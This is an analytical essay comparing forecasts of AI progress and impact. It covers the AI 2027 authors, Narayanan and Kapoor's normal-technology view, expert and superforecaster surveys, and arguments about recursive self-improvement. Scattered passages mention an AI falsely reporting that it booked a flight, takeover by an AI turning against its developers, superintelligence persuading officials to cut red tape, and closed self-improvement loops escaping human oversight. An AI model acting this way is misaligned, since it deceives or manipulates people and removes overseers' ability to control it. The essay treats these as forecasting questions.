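Carlini wrote the first draft of the joint statement from his conversations with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor, who then revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The version in Asterisk has eleven points of agreement, five about what will happen and six about policy.

First, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI. When AI below that level automates a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. When it automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress accelerates, but not dramatically. Industries hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. The *AI 2027* authors thus accept much of Narayanan's argument about the surgeon, at least for weaker AI. This is hard to reconcile with their scenario, in which AI that still falls short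 of top experts triples the pace of algorithmic progress. They address this in a footnote, saying that AI may stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

All five also agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal. Such AI would adapt at least as well as top humans, so it could also take the new tasks that people would otherwise move to.

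The authors expect AI to match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. Their more concrete claim is weaker. They believe it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Someone could agree with that whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

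Their statement about everyday tasks has the same problem. They say none of them would be "that surprised" if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A person can think an outcome fairly unlikely and still not be very surprised by it, so the statement tells us little about what they expect.

They are more definite about strong AGI, which they say will probably not arrive before 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with humans still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. "Probably not" implies only that the probability of arrival is below 50%, and the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, could have put the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at 40% and Narayanan could have put it at 1%, a 40-fold difference between two people who agree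 on the sentence.

Kokotajlo has since abandoned this agreement. In the November 2026 conversation with Erdil, he put the chance above 50%, and Patel reports that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many other people reconsidering their dates that month after a METR report. The two teams' forecasts for the next few years had overlapped partly because the *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later during 2025, and the overlap shrank when the team moved them earlier again.

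The last factual agreement is that AI will be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution, leaving people to control AI and decide how to use it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think the internet comparison will hold only briefly, until AI becomes more important than any earlier technology.

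The five authors also agree on several policies, though people can support the same precaution for different reasons. All five consider AI alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons. They favour independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect external bottlenecks to prevent one.

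### What they left in dispute

The teams disagree about how well benchmark scores measure real usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that they do not measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI system could be superhuman at SWE-Bench, a test of fixing reported problems in software, and still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team accepts that the gap between scores and usefulness is important but thinks it is smaller. They treat some tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. So when AI passes these tests, as both teams expect, they will draw different conclusions.

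The dispute about jobs has a similar difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor's 50-year prediction seems to conflict with their view that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Narayanan's conversation with Cotra suggests how both could be true. He sees a job as a bundle of tasks and expects its definition to shift quickly towards whatever AI cannot yet do. In 2050, AI might do nearly everything an accountant did in 2025, while people called accountants do other tasks better than AI can. Anyone testing the prediction therefore has to decide in advance whether to use the old list of tasks or the new one. *AI 2027* implies that strong AGI would beat humans on both.

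The most testable disagreement in the joint statement is in a footnote about the kind of unreliability that would make an AI system fail to book a flight and then lie about having done so. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think developers will fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will probably take much longer. These predictions can be compared almost directly because they concern the same ability, and by late 2035 only the first team would expect AI to have it. The ability is also similar to that of the personal assistant that Narayanan had told Cotra would shift his thinking.

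Finally, they disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which crowded into a parking lot one night and began honking at one another. Engineers are unlikely to think of testing for that before the cars are on the road. *AI 2027* treats current systems as precursors of strong AGI and expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

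Several of the exchanges raise the same question of how much real-world experience an AI system needs before it can do a new job well. Cotra asked whether 10,000 examples might be enough. In the June debate, Kokotajlo accepted that superintelligence would still have to learn from real-world data, but thought it would need less than humans do. Toner and colleagues divide the question into how much data a system needs to learn a task ("sample efficiency") and how far a field depends on trial and error in which each experiment builds on the last. If AI needs little data and can run its trials in simulation, a system that automates AI research could soon do many other things. Otherwise there will be a delay between automation inside AI companies and large effects outside them.

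In principle, researchers could measure this long before strong AGI exists. Cotra had looked for a good test without success, because it is hard to confirm that a model is learning something it did not already know from training.

### Whether they mean the same thing by strong AGI

The joint statement gives the views of five people who were willing to spend months comparing them. It does not cover the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, or of sceptics who think current AI is mostly hype. The five revised the statement until everyone was satisfied, which also favoured agreement. Comparing numbers for a single event is cruder, but it shows how far apart two people are, as it did for Kokotajlo and Erdil. Patel adds that the two did not consider their difference huge, since either number would call for a serious plan. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no such numbers in the joint statement.

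A more serious problem is that the two teams understand strong AGI differently. They share a definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor add that strong AGI is a joint property of the system and its environment. On their view, you can't determine whether a system on a company's servers is strong AGI without specifying its environment.

Suppose that in 2030 an AI company has a system that matches top experts on everything its researchers can test, but nobody outside the company has used it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would probably call it strong AGI and conclude that AI is no longer a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that it is not strong AGI because it has not yet learned to work in hospitals or courts. Both teams could still agree that AI is normal before strong AGI, yet disagree about whether this system is normal.

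Their agreement that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal is also close to true by definition, because both teams derive it from the assumption that such AI adapts at least as well as top humans. It is even closer to true by definition for Narayanan and Kapoor, because if a system can become strong AGI only through extensive real-world experience, its early arrival would mean that AI had already spread much faster than they expect.

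The central agreement is therefore partly verbal, since the two teams understand "strong AGI" differently, but each team also made a concession. Narayanan and Kapoor named a development that would show their view had failed, which matters because they had declined to describe 2035 or 2045. The *AI 2027* authors accepted that AI well below strong AGI will work mostly as a tool and spread gradually, a claim they could have rejected under either definition.

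The teams could avoid the ambiguity by dropping the term and forecasting two events separately. In the first, an AI company has a system that matches top experts on every task the company can test internally. In the second, ordinary organisations use AI to do most of today's jobs at that standard. Kokotajlo estimates about a year from superintelligence to a fully automated economy, which suggests a short interval between the two events. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies either that the interval would last decades or that the first event cannot happen until much of the second has. The five wrote in Asterisk that they were still working together on measurements that would distinguish their two futures early. The interval could be one of these measurements, and a single occupation, such as software engineering, would give them a first estimate before the whole economy had changed.

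## What surveys and dated forecasts show

Narayanan and Kapoor have not put a probability on takeover, so there is no estimate of theirs to compare with Kokotajlo's. Other people with roughly similar views have given probabilities, some of them over two very different horizons. If sceptical and worried forecasters disagree mainly about dates, their probabilities should get closer as the horizon lengthens.

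### Sceptical and concerned forecasters over 1,000 years

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them spend eight weeks debating it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptical group had two AI experts and nine superforecasters, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as people with unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The concerned group had eleven experts recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

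The sceptics and the concerned group were mainly asked to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Eight weeks of argument persuaded hardly anyone. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the new attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

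The participants also forecast bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale, which is the lesson usually drawn, as in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). But the 1,000-year question also covered more kinds of catastrophe than the shorter-term one. Besides extinction, it counted a fall in population to below half the 2023 level and a fall in the median country's well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. (Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.) So the gap between the groups could have narrowed because of the longer period or the additional outcomes.

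An appendix makes it possible to separate the two causes, because participants also forecast the wider set of outcomes for the period before 2100.

| Outcome | Period | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes | To 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

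Broadening the outcome and lengthening the horizon both affected the gap between the groups, but which one narrowed it more depends on how the gap is measured. As a ratio, most of the narrowing came from broadening the outcome beyond existential catastrophe, with the horizon still at 2100. In percentage points, broadening the outcome made the gap larger, and all the narrowing came from the longer horizon. The survey did not include a question about existential catastrophe alone over 1,000 years, so its results can't show whether a longer horizon reconciles the groups on extinction.

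The two groups also considered different disasters most likely. For the period to 2100, the concerned group gave the highest probability, 12%, to AI intentionally causing extinction, which the sceptics put at 0.02%. The sceptics gave their highest probability, 4%, to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. Humans still control AI in that scenario, so a sceptic could assign a high probability to the wider set of bad outcomes and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that takeover is very unlikely.

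The timing fits the idea of a dispute about dates somewhat better. For the wider set, the concerned group gave 35% to the years before 2100, 3% to the following century and 1% to the rest of the millennium. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (Their figures add up to more than 30% because each is the median answer to a separate question.)

But the groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that is better than humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. In the two-factor formula, the arrival factors are therefore almost equal at this capability level, and nearly all of the gap in existential risk comes from the danger factor. Dividing the medians, and assuming that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, gives a danger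 factor of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

The two groups differed on timing when the threshold was higher. Participants also forecast the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The medians were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks would take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The 405-year difference therefore reflects expectations about deployment and control as well as ability.

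The sceptics and the concerned group gave estimates that did not overlap when asked how likely world output was to grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The sceptics' answers ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%, and the concerned group's from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. Both groups were forecasting the same outcome over the same period, so they disagreed widely about how fast AI will change the economy. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply for safety. Ten thought it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no connection. Some reasoned that the growth would be a sign of how powerful AI had become, others that it would be a sign that people could control it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economic question and the safety question are largely separate.

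### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Changing the capability level in a survey question can shift the answer by decades, even when the two levels ought to be the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, 15% of those contacted. All had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before.

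One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. Another group of 774 forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The survey asked both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

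The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the two questions to different participants, so no individual contradicted themselves. But participants were assigned to questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. It was wider in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, at 77 and 104 years.

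Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of occupations than for tasks. The respondents who forecast occupations had first considered four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further off. They may also have pictured more physical work, or forecast adoption despite the instructions. Only the respondents who forecast tasks had been told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

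*AI 2027* tracks what an AI system can do, task by task, while Narayanan thinks about whole occupations and the organisations around them. If the choice between tasks and occupations can produce a 69-year gap within one population of researchers, it could also explain some of the gap between the two author teams, though the survey doesn't measure how much.

Even the format of a question affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a stated probability of being reached, and half gave the probability that it would be reached by a stated year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years ahead in the first format and 34 years ahead in the second.

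Some respondents also estimated what would happen once machines could do every task, regardless of when that occurred. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The chances of machines becoming vastly better than humans at every profession were put at 10% and 60% over the same periods. The typical researcher therefore doubted the pace of *AI 2027*, where superintelligence comes within months of the first superhuman coder, but thought superintelligence would probably follow within 30 years.

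Extending the horizon made little difference to these researchers' estimates of risk. The median chance they gave that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% both with no time limit and within 100 years (the means were 16.2% and 14.4%). That makes sense for people who expect very capable AI by mid-century, since most of the danger they foresee would fall within 100 years. A third group, asked only about such catastrophes resulting from humans being unable to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this is one way for the broader event to happen and so can't be more likely.

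### The surveys of 2026

Since 2025 FRI has run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called LEAP. The most relevant results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel forecast the arrival of "AGI", which the main text defines as a commercially available system that:

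- outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they perform, measured against human performance in 2025;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same report uses a different wording, which requires the system to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The first version sets a lower standard, at least for the quality of the work.

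The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it did, the experts' median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. News stories tend to report these years without the assumption. Multiplying the experts' medians together gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because there may be no one on the panel who holds that combination of views.

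The panellists forecast whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and their future opinion could lag behind the technology or run ahead of it. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented forecasts of what panellists would think as probabilities of the events themselves.

These forecasts give some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade of November 2025 would prove their view wrong, and the median expert gives FRI's somewhat different milestone at most about a 20% chance even by 2039. But the same expert thinks AI will probably outperform most professionals at desk work by 2065, ten years before the end of the period covered by Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about jobs. FRI's definition uses 2025 performance as its standard, so defenders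 of that prediction can't appeal to redefined occupations here, although they could still point to physical work.

Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison. On average, experts put a 35% chance on level 8 and another 35% on the two higher levels, which correspond to agriculture and the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Even matching electricity's impact by 2040 would be fast by the standards of the normal-technology view.

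Between mid-2025 and 2026, the average rating rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters among the 264 people who answered this question both times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an aggregate forecast can move simply because different people are forecasting, and following the same people avoids this problem.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, among a group who forecast AI progress for 2025, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI describes the group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their milestone was also less demanding than the one in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. The AI Futures Project's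 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out plumbing and surgery. The 17-year gap between the group's median and the 2023 survey's median of 2047 therefore reflects different people, a different milestone and a later survey date, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

Asking everyone about the same milestone and deadline avoids at least part of this problem. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares polls of its own staff and of US adults, both taken in August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly about the next four years. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased systems than the public does, but they have also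 chosen to work at a company that expects rapid progress. The question was also about AI's capabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not count as evidence about how quickly society will change.

### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Two forecasts from November 2026 look ten years apart. Earlier that year, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid advances in mathematics. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

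These are different milestones, so both forecasts could be right. An AI system could match the best experts in every field in 2030, but full automation might not follow until 2040 because most firms had not reorganised around it and there were too few robots to do the physical work. That ten-year gap is much shorter than the 69 years between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations in Grace and colleagues' survey.

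Erdil also gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is closer to Patel's subject but still a different event. It would require AI to *exceed* every human expert, through one particular route, and at least a year before Patel's deadline. A person could hold both views, but only by expecting the probability to rise steeply between 2029 and the end of 2030. The two probably do disagree, since Erdil expects slower progress in general. Measuring the disagreement would require Erdil's probability that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, or Patel's median for full automation.

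| Who | When they answered | Milestone | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasters described by Epoch AI | 2025 | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
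| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | 2026 | Same | 2047 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

All of the years are medians or 50% points except Patel's, which is a plain expectation.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

None of these people's answers can be taken as the views of either author team. The 2023 sceptics come closest to Narayanan and Kapoor, and some of them expected AI to remain a tool with effects like the internet's. But their median answer was that AI would eventually displace humans as the main force in the world, which Narayanan and Kapoor have not predicted for any year. FRI also chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the group medians don't show how common either view is.

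Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that any probability of AI catastrophe is only a personal judgement. Writing it as "20%" makes it look more precise than it is.

The surveys contain a good deal of evidence that estimates of existential risk from AI are unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format of the question. People who had seen example odds of rare events gave much lower answers. The notes that the sceptics of 2023 left with their forecasts are equally strong evidence. One doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher. Another raised an estimate a hundredfold in two steps, the second "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A third broke the catastrophe into a series of steps, multiplied the probabilities and got about a hundredth of the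 figure they had been giving.

I think this is enough to discredit the exact numbers, and probably any policy that depends on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. It weakens the comparison between groups less, because a wording effect that lowers everyone's answers would not explain why one group said 0.12% and the other 20% on the same question, or why their growth forecasts did not overlap. If nobody can justify an estimate of 20%, the same objection applies to 0.12% and to "very unlikely".

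Forecasts of what AI can do have a firmer basis because people can check them, and so far the errors have mostly been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one. The 2025 forecasters were an exception. Their median benchmark forecasts were about right, and they also gave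 the earliest dates for high-level machine intelligence. This record is a reason to lean towards earlier dates for AI's abilities than the large surveys give, but not to change the estimates of catastrophe, which have no such record.

A survey can also ask about the consequences of a given AI capability instead of the probability of a catastrophe. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI matched top AI researchers by 2027. Because the date and capability level were fixed, the experts and superforecasters could disagree only about the consequences. Kokotajlo had asked Narayanan much the same question in their June 2025 debate, but Narayanan answered without giving a number.

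## What each side expects if AI exceeds human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say when AI will reach a given level of ability, but they discuss at length what would follow if it did, as does *AI 2027*. Comparing these conditional claims sets aside the disagreement about dates. This section compares them at three increasing levels of ability: AI that runs all the research inside an AI company, AI that matches top humans at nearly everything, and AI far beyond any human.

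### If AI automates the research inside a company

Some people in the industry expect AI to reach this level soon. One is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end, and thinks the future beyond that point will be nearly impossible to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can forecast one thing about it, which is that the effects on the rest of society would still be slow. They argue roughly as follows:

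1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it.
2. A new ability has large effects only after diffusion, which usually takes decades.
3. Many of the limits on how fast this happens, and on what AI can achieve at all, lie outside the AI system.
4. Self-improvement changes only the system's technical design.
5. It therefore leaves the outside limits in place, and the effects stay gradual however fast the research goes.

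The argument depends mostly on step 3, and medicine is a standard example. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and that no computation in a laboratory can replace them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds three limits on what AI can learn. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Firms may refuse to share sensitive data, so AI systems have to learn similar lessons separately at each firm. And new knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reason.

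Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have taken about 20 years to develop because each version needed painstaking trials on real roads. Newman interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as predicting that most AI progress will resemble Waymo's, with each round of improvement starting only after the previous version is widely used. If so, an automated research team would spend much of its time waiting for data.

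There are two external-bottleneck arguments. The first is that limits on use slow the effects of an existing AI system, and the second is that limits on learning slow the arrival of a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor need only the first to show that the economy will change gradually. The bolder claim in their guide, that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, depends on the second.

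### Narayanan's four kinds of progress

In the keynote, Narayanan criticized people in AI for treating AGI and superintelligence as almost automatic results of self-improvement. He compared them to explorers who use one name for all the islands of Hawaii, which causes no problems until their ship gets close. He distinguished four kinds of progress and said that none of them implies another.

| Kind of progress | What it means | What Narayanan thinks stands in the way |
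|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its own successor | Little, in a weak form; a strong form would have to replace the whole research community |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across a range of mental abilities | Creativity and other abilities that are hard to test |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Reliability, integration with existing systems, unwritten knowledge and regulation |
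| Superintelligence | AI leaves humans far behind | Clinical trials and similar delays, limits on what anyone can predict, and the fact that people with AI tools improve too |

A company that announces AI self-improvement could mean either of two very different things. It could mean that a language model proposes many small changes to a training setup, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works, which Narayanan regards as a glorified version of a search that researchers automated long ago. Or it could mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into improving AI.

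Narayanan expects early self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those gains. He expects it to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. In July, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Two months later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, which casts some doubt on his view. A computer can check answers in mathematics, so his distinction between checkable and uncheckable work still holds, but checkable work now includes some of the hardest research that people do.

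"None implies another" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because one event can make another much more likely without implying it, as drought does with famine. *AI 2027* needs only a link of that sort. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks this kind of view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed. Most of Narayanan's examples count against the speed. If an AI system designs a cure for cancer that needs a 12-year trial, the cure will still arrive 12 years later.

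### Alexander's reply on adoption, learning and speed

Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, accepts that many institutions will be slow to adopt AI but argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how soon a technology matters. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Alexander replies that the institutions using this software are the most cautious adopters. He adds that staff often use AI before their institutions adopt it, citing one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

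Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading because they combine trivial and serious uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

*AI as Normal Technology* may well be right that doctors will adopt AI slowly, but Alexander's case for faster adoption is hard to answer when applied to AI companies, the adopters that matter most at this level of capability. They face little regulation and their staff are expert users, so stages of adoption that take decades in a hospital might take them days. On governments and armed forces, he cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies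 in 2025. *AI 2027* had not expected such contracts until late 2026.

Alexander also expects a company with superintelligence to use it against the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Whether that could work depends on the bottleneck. Some limits are physical, such as the time a cancer trial needs to show whether patients survive, and a better AI system can't change those. Other limits are social, such as the rule that requires the trial, and people can lift those if persuaded. To rule out AI persuading them, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on their prediction that AI will not beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even that might not be enough, because an official may think cutting red tape is a good idea.

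Narayanan and Kapoor also leave slow diffusion out of their case on misuse. Their May 2026 newsletter essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, bases that case on the balance between attackers and defenders, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The same seems true of an AI system that turns against its developers. It would need enough access to its own company's computers, but would not need law firms and hospitals to adopt it first. Slow diffusion therefore offers little reassurance about takeover, and the normal-technology view has to rely on human control instead.

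Alexander also disputes the idea that AI must learn as slowly as Waymo's cars did. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. He concludes that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, not because learning to drive on real roads has to take that long. Efficiency can improve as AI improves, and he sees no reason it should stop at the human level. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how efficient it would have to be to learn something useful about society from them.

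A reader of the reply objected that teenagers do not start from nothing. People learning to ride a motorcycle turn the handlebars in a counterintuitive way without being taught, perhaps because the brain already has circuits for something similar. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised a different doubt in their original essay, that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning efficient everywhere. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also argues that a data shortage could hold progress back even as AI takes over AI research.

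Newman suggests that believers in fast progress might argue, much as Cotra did, that skills an AI system learns in the laboratory, such as coding, would carry over to other work. Nobody has shown that they would carry over far enough. Alexander's example of the teenage driver establishes the more modest point that a learner can need far less real-world experience than Waymo's cars did, so the 20 years those cars took do not show how long learning has to take.

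Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees but points out that gradual growth can be extremely fast. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which you wouldn't want to ski down even though any point on it is barely higher than the point a millimetre away.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) helps make this more precise by considering the "generation time", which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from an AI system to the better system it helps build. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. However, growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at any fixed date.

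Suppose each generation takes three months. If every system is twice as capable as the last, on some agreed measure, capability grows 16-fold in a year. If the gains themselves grow, so that the four steps multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it grows 1,024-fold, which is still finite, as it is on every later date. Capability could reach infinity only if the generations shortened quickly, for instance by half each time. Three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on add up to six months, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time.

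The argument that learning has limits is in effect an argument about how long each generation takes. If a company can train and test each successor in its own data centres, a generation might take a few months. If each successor has to learn from two years of use in hospitals, courts and offices, the same 1,024-fold gain takes eight years instead of one. Narayanan and Alexander could therefore agree on all the mathematics and still expect the next decade to go very differently. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

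At this level, the two sides still disagree about how far the systems inside the company can improve before they need the outside world.

The two sides have moved closer on safety. In a Substack note about a chart from Anthropic, Narayanan predicted that AI could take over every task people can specify, while humans would still do the hard-to-define work that connects those tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points of oversight to stay in control. But he adds that human control could break down under "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop with no such points, and that this loop may be a better target for regulation than computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds something close to such a loop.

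### If AI matches top humans at nearly everything

In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within a decade. Eight months later, Narayanan told the conference that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory will put everybody out of work. These claims seem to conflict, since several companies are trying to build strong AGI in their laboratories.

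As worded, the two statements are consistent, because the joint statement is about AI that people have developed *and deployed*, while the keynote is about what happens in the laboratory before deployment. This leaves open how long deployment would take if a laboratory built AI as able as top humans.

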